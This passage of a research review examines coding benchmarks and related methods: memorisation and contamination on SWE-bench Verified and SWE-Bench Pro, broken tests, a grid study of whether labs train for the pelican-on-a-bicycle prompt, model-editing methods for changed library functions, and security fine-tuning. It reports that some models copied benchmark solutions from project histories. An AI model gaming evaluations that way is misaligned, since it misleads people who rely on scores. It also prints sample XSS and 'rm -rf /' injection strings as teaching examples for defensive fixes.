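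The conclusion about particular tasks is better supported, since o3 scored 17 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the newer issues, a gap too large to be chance. But the gap could have causes other than memory. Annotators selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. A model's knowledge of a project may also be out of date by the time of a newer issue, because the developers have moved or added files.

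In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the official fix had changed and asked each model to write them again, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's answer also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. For GPT-4.1, it was 8.3%, 6.1% and 6.0%.

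A fix often changes only a few lines of a function, so a model could produce much of this overlap by remembering the old, faulty version. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few points closer to the fixed version than to the faulty one. On the newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the faulty version. This comparison is the study's most useful evidence that models remember some of the fixes themselves, but the effect is small, and most of the overlap must come from code that the fix left unchanged.

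The third test gave models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% of tasks, the lowest share, and Claude 4 Opus did so on 31.6%, the highest. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified. Without newer issues for comparison, we can't tell how many of the reproduced passages were short lines that any good programmer would have written. The recall test that Chen and colleagues ran before disguising repositories has the same weakness.

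### OpenAI's search for memorised fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more persistent search. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out any prior knowledge of the task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 could see the official fix and the tests, and it could change its approach after each answer. When a model appeared to have a lot of prior knowledge, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to it.

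The strongest published example comes from Gemini. The prompt contained only a request for the exact task and fix and the identifier `django__django-11099`, which isn't enough to work out either one. Gemini's response identified the bug, that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and gave the correct file and the exact fix, which replaced `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions.

The other two examples are less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the Astropy project word for word, but the comment was in code that the fix deleted, so the model could have learned it from any earlier copy of the repository. GPT-5.2 produced the exact line that fixed another Django issue, but its prompt included most of the issue's title, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Someone who knows Django could write most of the fix from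 that hint, although the official line also checks for a missing password.

OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks, but it doesn't say how many. The examples show that the models have seen some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is evidence that recalled knowledge can affect scores. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It may have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, but the knowledge helped it pass either way.

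OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same search found fewer and milder cases there, and no complete fix. Concerns about memorisation soon arose for SWE-Bench Pro too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement has a note on evidence of memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it also disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks.

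### A grid around one famous prompt

A developer might also train a model for a single well-known task. The blogger Simon Willison tests new models by asking them for an SVG drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG is a text format that describes a picture by its shapes, positions and colours. The prompt is now so well known that people often ask whether AI companies train for it.

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argues that a company that trained a model for this task would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other animals on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He also thinks the pelicans are still too poor to suggest successful training, and quotes an OpenAI employee who denied that the company optimises its models for SVG art.

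In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran a systematic version of Willison's test. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including Willison's original. Seven models from different companies drew each combination three times, producing 1,008 images. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each image from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

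Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd out of 48. This ranking alone says little, because a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, and a bicycle harder than a skateboard. Castillo therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that splits each score into several parts:

- the company's general level
- the average score for that combination of animal and vehicle
- the company's extra points for pelicans, for bicycles and for the exact pair

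Suppose the average company scores 3.5 on pelicans riding bicycles, and one company usually scores 0.2 above average, so its expected score is 3.7. If it scores 4.3 instead, the regression splits the remaining 0.6 points among the three extra terms, based on the company's scores for other pelicans and other bicycles.

With seven companies and three extra terms each, there were 21 tests. The only one with a p-value below 0.05 was for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got 0.27 extra points for bicycles (p = 0.022). Even if no company had trained for the prompt, chance would produce about one such result in 21 tests (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). Gemini's p-value is also far above 0.002, the threshold after the standard correction for 21 tests. The largest bonus for the exact pair was GLM-5.2's 0.35 points, which was not significant.

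Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. The pelican faced right in all 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, and no other combination faced right every time. But 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings faced right, and with 48 combinations, it isn't very surprising that one of them always did.

The study's results make a large advantage on the famous prompt unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. The confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points, on a scale with four points between the lowest and highest score. Each company's result for the exact pair is also based on only three drawings.

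The regression would also miss a boost shared by all companies, because it compares each company with the average. If every company had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, the better drawings would make that combination look easier in the regression. The low raw ranking makes a large shared boost unlikely.

The grid also cannot detect training on SVG drawings in general, which Castillo says Google does openly, because such training should improve all 48 combinations. That improvement carries over to a user's request for an otter on a scooter, whether or not the famous prompt inspired the training.

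### How faulty tests distort the evidence

The evidence from SWE-bench Verified is reliable only if its tests accept correct solutions, and some of them reject correct ones. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The audited tasks aren't a representative sample, because OpenAI chose those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which would be 297 tasks.

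In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one issue was a request for the code checker Pylint to read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue, so a working solution fails if it uses another name.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one official change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

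Hidden requirements like these favour a model that remembers the official fix. The best submissions resolved only 31% of the tasks that seemed to have them. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so small gains near the top could easily come from remembering or guessing unstated details.

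Differences in test quality can also distort comparisons between old and new tasks. If fresh tasks have had less human screening than SWE-bench Verified, they may contain more faulty tests, and a model's lower score on them could be mistaken for an effect of unfamiliarity. Faulty tests can also hide a real effect, because a task that no honest solution can pass fails both before and after a change and so can't contribute to the variant gap. The same applies to the fresh-task control for disguised repositories.

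### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each of the 286 flagged tasks, found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the 731.

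Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers identified this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Unlike the others, this flaw raises scores, so the total share of broken tasks doesn't show whether a model's published score is too high or too low.

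OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra criticises the company for publishing the findings of both audits without labels for the individual tasks. With those labels, other researchers could recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks and check how much of an apparent memory effect remains.

### Replacements for the flawed benchmarks

According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, in its index of coding agents in June 2026. Some models had copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from the projects' histories.

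The change raised the index score of GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. One unreliable benchmark can change which agent appears to be better, but the new ranking doesn't show that DeepSWE's tasks are unfamiliar to the models.

Another option is to repair the old benchmark. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The other 251 changed only through improvements to the shared grading software. The new version has 642 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that automatic audits had flagged. To test a repaired description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its official fix wrote a solution from the new text.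 The repair counted as successful only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

Dan and colleagues usually discarded tasks whose tests were wrong. When a task's description was incomplete, they added the missing requirement rather than change the test to suit the description. For example, one task asked for a list of installed Mac applications, and the test expected an application with an unreadable name to appear as `Sample`. The original description didn't say to remove the ending `.app`, so agents returned `Sample.app` and failed. No earlier agent set-up had solved this task, but all five systems in the comparison did once the description mentioned the ending.

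The researchers also picked out 51 hard tasks, each of which at least two of five model families had failed. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2 | 52.9 |

The near-perfect scores show that few of the strongest systems' remaining failures on SWE-Bench Pro were due to a lack of ability, but not how the models arrived at their solutions. Dan and colleagues blocked the agents' internet access to stop them looking up the official fixes. But the fixes are older than the models, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have memorised them in training.

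Repairing the descriptions doesn't rule out the possibility that models remember the official fixes, because the repairs don't change the answers. The large differences on the hard tasks don't rule it out either, since a stronger model may be better at both solving problems and remembering fixes. The benchmark would need new tasks of similar difficulty, or variants on which the official fix no longer works, to distinguish the two.

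## Patching a model for one changed function or known bug

A language model's knowledge of a library goes out of date when the library changes. If Python's `sorted` started to put the largest number first, existing models would still write `sorted(xs)[-2]` to get the second-largest number. A model can also learn a bug from its training data and repeat it for many users, and some of these bugs are security weaknesses. Retraining a large model for every such failure would be too expensive. In *Neuron Patching*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023) argue instead for a hotfix, a small, quick patch to the model itself that needs only a few examples.

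Such patches require few computing resources. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that patching a 7-billion-parameter model usually takes no more than 48 gigabytes of GPU memory. The fastest of its six methods took about two seconds per patch.

After a good patch for `sorted`, the model would write `sorted(xs)[1]` for the second-largest number. It would also write `sorted(prices)[-1]` for the lowest price, even if the patch was made using only the second-largest task. It would leave `xs[-1]`, the last item of an unsorted list, unchanged.

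### How the methods change a model

In each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and transforms these vectors with large matrices of weights. Many editing methods treat one kind of matrix as a memory that takes in the vector for a certain context and returns information that belongs to that context.

Constrained fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected answer but adjusts only one matrix in one layer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, no weight could move by more than 0.0001. The limit protects the model's other behaviour but restricts how much the model can learn.

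GRACE stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each edit, it stores the vector of the request's last token as a key. It then trains a second vector, the value, to make the model produce the corrected answer. GRACE measures the distance between each new request's vector and the stored keys. If a key is close enough, GRACE inserts that key's value into the model's calculation. Otherwise the model runs as it did before the edit.

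ROME, MEMIT and PMET rewrite weights directly. Suppose W is the matrix to edit, k is the vector for the request, and v is the output that would lead to the corrected answer. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ with

W′k = v

and, among the matrices that satisfy this, picks the one that changes the outputs for other contexts the least. A formula gives the solution without any further training. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can store many edits at once. PMET works in a similar way but calculates the desired output more narrowly, to avoid storing irrelevant information.

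Researchers designed these three methods to edit facts, such as the name of a prime minister. The full procedure first locates the layers that hold the fact. Li and colleagues skipped this step because earlier work had found that the usual way of locating facts doesn't predict where an edit will succeed. They edited the layers that other researchers had chosen for Llama 2, a general model. These may be the wrong layers for some coding models, so the results could understate how well the methods can work.

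MALMEN trains a second network to convert the weight changes that ordinary training would make into changes that should correct the answer without disturbing unrelated answers.

### Repairing one wrong token

Gu and colleagues' method, MINT, works on single tokens. Suppose a model has written `sorted(xs)[` and now considers `-` the most likely next token, although `1` would be right. MINT first estimates how much each neuron, a small unit within a layer, contributes to the wrong choice. It then calculates a direction s, which points from the model's internal representation of `-` towards that of `1`. If r stands for a neuron's weights, the patched weights are

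r′ = (r + αs) / (1 + α)

where α controls the size of the change. MINT uses the smallest α that makes the right token as likely as this neuron can make it. After a trial run to find the neurons whose repair helps most, it patches one neuron at a time until `1` becomes the most likely token. If it reaches a fixed limit without success, it restores the original weights. Most repairs need only one or two neurons.

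Gu and colleagues tested MINT on completing lines of code, writing shellcode (short programs typically used in attacks) and translating English into Bash commands. Compared with earlier methods, MINT raised the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference by 5.7% to 20.8% for StarCoder2-3B and by 3.9% to 18.5% for CodeLlama-7B.

These gains measure how well MINT corrects failures, not how well the corrections transfer to other problems. A patch that favours `1` over `-` after an opening bracket could also turn `xs[-1]` into `xs[1]`. Gu and colleagues built a separate benchmark for generalisation and side effects and describe MINT as reliable on both. But a next-token repair doesn't include the reason the token was wrong, and a new problem that uses the changed `sorted` may need a different index or a different loop.

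### The same request in other words

Li and colleagues tested the smallest change from the edited case, rewording a request so that its correct answer stays the same. They took 21,055 short requests for Python code from the programming forum Stack Overflow, edited a model to give the reference answer to each one, and had a language model reword the requests. To check for side effects, they found the five requests most similar to each one in the rest of the collection and tested whether the edited model still answered them as before.

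The table shows the results for CodeLlama-7B, as the percentage of outputs that matched the expected text exactly.

| Method | Edited request | Reworded request | Similar but unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 4.8 | 0.5 | 68.6 |
| ROME | 48.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 8.2 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| PMET | 12.0 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| MALMEN | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
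| GRACE | 93.7 | 0.0 | 92.9 |

GRACE stored nearly every answer, but it returned almost none of them when the request was reworded. ROME carried more than a third of its answers over to reworded requests, but it also changed nearly every answer to unrelated requests. The new answers to unrelated requests shared very little text with the old ones, so the strictness of exact matching doesn't explain these changes.

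GRACE fails because of how it determines which requests an edit covers. Li and colleagues measured the distances between stored keys and other requests, and found that reworded versions of the edited request were often no closer to the key than requests for something else, so no single cut-off distance could separate the two groups.

They therefore built A-GRACE, which averages the vectors of all the tokens in a request instead of using only the last token's vector. It then passes the average through a small network trained to place rewordings close together and different requests far apart. For CodeLlama, the match rate on the reworded requests rose from almost zero to 64.5%, but the rate on the similar requests fell from 92.9% to 37.5%, although the paper describes the result as an improvement without significant declines elsewhere. The other two models showed the same trade-off. Much of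 the text in the changed answers stayed the same, but a user who asks for a different operation needs the difference to be right.

A-GRACE did much better when the task was to describe what code does. CodeLlama's match rate on the near variants, which had renamed variables, rose from 11.5% to 97.1%, and its answers about other code stayed almost as stable as with GRACE. Different functions are probably easier to tell apart than one-line requests, which may differ only in a word such as "ascending" or "descending".

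All of these tests reuse the edited answer, so they can't show whether a model can use a changed function in any other program.

### New problems that need the changed function

Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUpdateArena*, tested whether a model can use an update to a function. They had GPT-4 invent 161 updates to 54 functions from seven Python packages, along with 670 programming problems that need the new features. They used invented updates because later models will probably see real ones in training. They checked the updates by hand and removed about half as duplicates or trivial changes.

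NumPy's `argsort` returns the order that would sort a list. One update gives it a new argument called `reverse`. A program might pass the tests whether it uses `argsort(x, reverse=True)` or calls the old `argsort(x)` and reverses the result itself.

To tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues ran each program twice. A program counted only if it passed every test with the updated function and failed at least one with the old function. The program with `reverse=True` counts because it passes with the updated function and fails with the old one, which doesn't accept that argument. The program that reverses the list itself passes both times, so it doesn't count.

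The researchers compared three ways of informing a model about an update: putting the documentation in the prompt, training the model on the documentation, and training it on two solved problems that used the update. For the third, they tested the model on the remaining problems for that update. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of five programs passed and used the update.

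| | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder v1 | DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 7.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Documentation in the prompt | 10.6 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| Training on documentation | 7.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Training on solved problems | 37.6 | 44.0 | 47.2 |

Training on the documentation made no significant difference. A model can learn to predict a manual page more accurately without using the function when it writes a program. Training on solved problems had a large effect, and because the test problems were new, this is transfer.

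However, some of the gain doesn't depend on the particular update. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 scored 50.3% after the usual training, 21.1% after training only on problems for other updates, and 4.3% without training. Perhaps the model learned from the other updates to expect new arguments in GPT-4's style, and guessed their names from the problem.

Training the models to patch one function also made two of the three around half as successful on a sample of HumanEval tasks, which are short and unrelated to the patch. Pass@1 fell from 39.8% to 17.0% for CodeLlama and from 67.1% to 37.3% for DeepSeek-Coder v1.5, but rose slightly for the older DeepSeek model.

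Models that used the update more after training also didn't always solve more problems. When any correct program counted, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's first-attempt success rate on the update problems fell from 46.8% before the training to 38.7% after it, while CodeLlama's stayed at about 28%. These models had often solved the problems without the new feature, and the training mainly changed how they solved them.

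### Using the function or avoiding it

Chhetri and colleagues tested more methods on their larger benchmark of changed functions. They built its 2,040 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The changes include:

- a new optional argument, which leaves old calls valid
- a new required argument, so that `bin(n)` becomes `bin(n, prefix_required=True)`
- a swapped order of arguments, so that `shutil.move` takes the destination before the source
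- a result wrapped in another structure, so that `math.sqrt(n)` becomes `math.sqrt(n)[0]`

The researchers edited CodeLlama-7B, CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B with seven methods and ran the resulting programs with the changed functions. The table shows pass@5 (%) after a single edit. Every figure was 100 with the original functions before the edit.

| Method | New uses: CodeLlama | New uses: CodeQwen | New uses: DeepSeek | Unrelated: CodeLlama | Unrelated: CodeQwen | Unrelated: DeepSeek |
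|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 63 | 68 | 66 | 88 | 92 | 80 |
| GRACE | 64 | 69 | 66 | 92 | 93 | 83 |
| A-GRACE | 62 | 66 | 64 | 90 | 94 | 82 |
| MALMEN | 44 | 51 | 57 | 68 | 67 | 61 |
| MEMIT | 26 | 58 | 23 | 37 | 81 | 28 |
| PMET | 32 | 65 | 25 | 47 | 91 | 37 |
| ROME | 35 | 55 | 26 | 45 | 75 | 36 |

Even the better scores on new uses include many solutions that work around the changed function instead of adopting it (using it correctly). Chhetri and colleagues counted the two separately on a narrower set of problems, which they selected using the reference solutions. After constrained fine-tuning, CodeLlama solved 40% of these problems, 17% by adopting the changed function and 23% by working around it.

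No method achieved adoption on more than 19% of the problems with any model. Workarounds outnumbered adoptions in 15 of the 21 combinations of method and model, though the paper says they did in all 21. Most of the six exceptions involved weight-rewriting methods that left the model producing few correct programs of either kind.

Some of the workarounds were much slower than the programs they replaced. One problem asks for the sum of a number's odd factors. An efficient program only checks for factors up to the square root, so for a trillion it checks a million numbers. After an edit to `math.sqrt`, CodeQwen wrote a program that checks every number up to a trillion. Another problem asks for a program that recognises prime numbers with up to 100 digits. The edited model replaced a fast method based on random numbers with one that tries possible divisors in turn, which would not finish in any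 practical time on numbers that large. Both programs passed because the tests used small inputs.

The researchers also tested problems that can't be solved without the function, such as reporting a system setting that only one function can read. There were probably only ten of these problems, since the scores are all multiples of 10%. The unedited models solved 40% to 80% of them within five attempts, but after an edit, no model solved more than 20%.

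### What the fall from 100% measures

The starting score of 100% results from selection, as in some of the tests of altered problems. The benchmark includes only problems that the unedited model had solved at least once in five attempts, so pass@5 would drop below 100% even if the researchers reran the unedited model.

GRACE gives an idea of the size of this effect, because it leaves the model unchanged unless a request comes close to a stored key. Its scores of 92%, 93% and 83% on unrelated problems are probably about what the unedited models would have got on a second run. An earlier version of the study, which had 210 unrelated problems and kept those that the models had failed, supports this. After a series of GRACE edits, CodeLlama's score on them went from 41.4% to 43.3%, CodeQwen's from 61.9% to 61.0% and DeepSeek's from 30.0% to 31.4%. GRACE thus had hardly any side effects there.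 Constrained fine-tuning scored at most four points lower than GRACE in the newer version, so its side effects were small. MEMIT's losses on CodeLlama and DeepSeek are far too large to have the same explanation.

The scores on new uses need a different baseline too. Li and colleagues found that GRACE almost never applied an edit to a reworded request, so it is unlikely to apply one to a new problem. Its scores of 64% to 69% should be close to those of an unedited model, which still passes when its program doesn't need the changed function or when the old call still works. Constrained fine-tuning scored within one point of GRACE on all three models, which suggests that it taught them almost nothing that carried over to new problems.

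Some of the adoptions may not reflect learning either. If a function gains only an optional argument, the usual call is still a correct use of it. Running the unedited models with the changed functions would show how many problems they solve, and how many adoptions they produce, without having learned about the changes.

The weak transfer is less surprising because many edits failed even on the problems used to make them, and a model can't transfer a patch it hasn't learned. In the earlier version of the study, for most functions, the model only had to use a new name, such as `math.square_root` instead of `math.sqrt`. Constrained fine-tuning still produced a correct program for only 16% of the edited problems with CodeLlama, 26% with CodeQwen and 19% with DeepSeek, with five attempts each. GRACE reached 65% with CodeLlama but only 4% with DeepSeek.

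This also helps to explain why fine-tuning did so much better in CodeUpdateArena. Liu and colleagues trained small added matrices without such a tight limit on the change, and repeated each solved problem. Their models needed a fairly high learning rate, or large steps in training, to beat documentation in the prompt. The stronger training taught the models to use the update, but it also did far more damage to two models' performance on unrelated tasks. Liu and colleagues also asked for the updated function in their prompts, which discourages workarounds.

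### Code that doesn't run and code that gives wrong results

An edited model's program can fail to compile, or it can run and give a wrong result. Python has no separate compiling step of the usual kind, but in this benchmark, compilation failures include broken syntax and calls that the changed function no longer accepts, such as `bin(n)` without its new required argument.

Chhetri and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the loss between the two causes. The pass rate is the share of problems with a program that compiles, multiplied by the share of those problems that also have a program that passes. When both shares fall, the loss attributed to each depends on which fall is counted first, so the method averages the results from both orders.

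For CodeLlama on new uses after constrained fine-tuning, the compile rate fell from 100% to 76% and the pass rate from 100% to 63%. Among the problems with a compiling program, 63/76 or about 83% were solved. The standard calculation gives:

| | Loss from compilation | Loss from wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation counted first | 100 − 76 = 24 | 76 − 63 = 13 |
| Wrong results counted first | 83 − 63 = 20 | 100 − 83 = 17 |
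| Average | 22 | 15 |

So compilation failures account for about 22 of the 37 points. On unrelated problems, the same model's compile rate stayed at 100%, and the entire 12-point loss came from wrong results. The fine-tuned model could still write valid Python, which suggests that the compilation failures on new uses came mostly from old calls to changed functions.

Compilation failures include both cases where the model hasn't learned the change and cases where the edit has damaged the model. In one problem, the program has to count the 1s in a number's binary form, which Python's `bin` provides. After the change to `bin`, CodeLlama edited with fine-tuning, GRACE, A-GRACE or MALMEN wrote a sensible program but still used the old call, which shows that it hadn't learned the change. Edits with three other methods damaged the model. With MEMIT, it wrote a function without the word `def` and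 with a stray bracket. With ROME, it stopped after the first line, and with PMET, it repeated the same fragment over and over.

A model can also use the changed function correctly and still fail. In a problem about raising a number to a very large power, the exponent is given as a list of digits. CodeQwen edited with MALMEN called the changed `pow` in the right form but used only the length of the list.

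### One edit after another

Libraries change continually, so a developer would soon need more than one patch. Chhetri and colleagues also applied the edits in succession, each to the model that the previous one had produced. These are the pass@5 scores in per cent:

| Method | New uses: CodeLlama | New uses: CodeQwen | New uses: DeepSeek | Unrelated: CodeLlama | Unrelated: CodeQwen | Unrelated: DeepSeek |
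|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 26 | 42 | 29 | 40 | 35 | 33 |
| GRACE | 52 | 58 | 55 | 92 | 95 | 81 |
| A-GRACE | 2 | 61 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| MALMEN, MEMIT, PMET, ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four methods in the last row left the models unable to solve any of the problems, and in most cases the models no longer produced code that compiled. ROME picks the change that disturbs other contexts least, but even a small disturbance stays in the weights, and each later edit adds to it. The earlier version of the study tracked this over as many as 287 edits and found that more than half of the total loss came within the first 10 to 20.

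With constrained fine-tuning, by contrast, CodeLlama and CodeQwen still wrote programs that compiled for most problems, but many of the programs gave wrong results. A single edit had done little harm, but repeated edits caused serious damage despite the limit on each weight.

GRACE kept its scores on unrelated problems because each edit adds an entry to the memory without changing the others. But it did worse on new uses than after a single edit, possibly because a larger memory has more keys that a new problem can match by mistake, which gives the model a value meant for another request. A-GRACE, which matches requests more freely, collapsed on two of the three models.

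These results show that a developer can't safely keep patching the same model with these methods. The developer could instead keep the original model and, whenever a new edit is needed, apply all the edits to it together. MEMIT was designed to make edits in batches, and a test that makes them one after another doesn't show how well that works.

### Putting the change in the prompt

All of these edited models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the results may not hold for larger or newer models. Larger models also need patching less if they can use information in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues added the documentation to the prompt, the share of problems that GPT-4 solved with the updated function rose from 5.7% to 57.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share rose from 3.6% to 71.9%. Both scored higher than any of the small models after training on solved problems. Newer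 models also used such information well in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments with invented libraries.

Putting documentation in the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't permanently damage the model, and a developer can remove it at any time. But it makes every request longer, and someone has to know which changes matter for the task. A coding agent can discover some changes by running its program. If `bin` needs a new argument, the old call produces an error that names the argument. If `sorted` returns its results in the opposite order, the old program runs without an error, and the agent will notice the change only if it reads about it or a test catches the wrong answer.

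## Security fixes tested on weaknesses left out of training

A model trained to stop writing one kind of security hole should ideally avoid related kinds too, whereas a patch for a changed function only has to work for that function. Security also allows a cleaner test of transfer than most coding failures, because a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), already sorts software weaknesses into numbered types. Researchers can train a model on some types and test it on others.

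The fix's training data leaves out some types of weakness, but pretraining data very probably includes descriptions of most common ones, along with a lot of secure and insecure code. This kind of test therefore measures whether the fix also changes how a model uses the rest of what it learned in pretraining.

### A greeting page and its relatives

This function builds a greeting for a web page:

```python
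def greeting(username):
    return f"<p>Welcome, {username}!</p>"
```

Code that inserts `{username}` directly into a web page works for a user called Ana. But if someone registers as `<script>alert(1)</script>`, the browser runs the text between the tags as a program. An attacker can use this weakness, called cross-site scripting (CWE-79), to run harmful code on the page. The fix is to write `{escape(username)}`, which uses a standard Python function to turn `<` into `&lt;`, so the browser displays the character instead of treating it as the start of a tag.

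The next function lists the files in a folder and has a related weakness, command injection (CWE-78):

```python
def list_folder(name):
    return subprocess.check_output(f"ls {name}", shell=True)
```

If a user enters `photos; rm -rf /`, the system lists the folder and then tries to delete every file on the computer. The usual fix is `subprocess.check_output(["ls", name])`, which passes the name separately so the system doesn't read it as a command. Both functions put a user's text where another program can interpret it as instructions, but they need different fixes, and adding `escape` to the second would not stop the attack.

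Memory-safety weaknesses are less closely related. In an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), for example, a C program might return the array element at a position chosen by the user without checking that the position is inside the array. The fix is to check first.

Types in the CWE catalogue overlap, so two CWE numbers don't always refer to distinct weaknesses. For example, CWE-119 covers any access outside a block of memory, including the reads that CWE-125 covers.

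A security score alone can be misleading, because a greeting function that returns nothing is secure but doesn't work. Newer studies therefore report the share of all programs that are both correct and secure, and the share of correct programs that are secure. If 80 of 100 programs are correct and 60 of those are also secure, the scores are 60% and 75%. The first score can never be higher than the second, because its total also includes any incorrect programs.

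### SafeCoder's gains stayed with the trained types

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) presented SafeCoder, which adds security examples to the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. Each example has a request and two programs that do the same job, one secure and one insecure. In one pair, the secure program creates a 2,048-bit encryption key and the insecure one creates a 1,024-bit key. Training makes the tokens specific to the secure program more likely and those specific to the insecure program less likely. It ignores the tokens that the two programs share.

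The training set had 1,268 examples covering 25 types of weakness in six programming languages. He and colleagues tested the models on 60 tasks, almost all covering types in the training set, and on 15 Python tasks covering ten types left out of training. They checked the programs with CodeQL, which searches code for weaknesses without running it. The table shows the percentage of secure programs after fine-tuning with and without SafeCoder's examples.

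| Model | Main tasks, without | Main tasks, with | Untrained types, without | Untrained types, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 | 92.1 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 | 91.2 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Phi-2 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 89.6 | 57.7 | 67.4 |

SafeCoder's average gain was 25 points on the main tasks and less than 2 on the weakness types left out of training. Mistral-7B gained 9.7 points on those types and could be an exception, but there were only 15 tasks, so a single task going from always insecure to always secure adds 6.7 points. He and colleagues conclude that SafeCoder doesn't generalise well across weakness types.

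Some of the untrained types were closely related to trained ones. The training set included cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. The untrained types included log injection, in which a user's text adds false entries to a log file, and passwords written directly into the code, which have little in common with any injection weakness. An average over such different types can hide some transfer between closely related ones.

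Another comparison suggests that the models needed examples of each type of weakness. When He and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B using only an older set of security examples, which covered nine types, it scored 74.1% on the main tasks instead of 92.1%. The model did poorly on the types missing from the older set.

### Training a model to look for weaknesses

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, trained reasoning models to search for possible weaknesses before they write code. SecPI has three steps:

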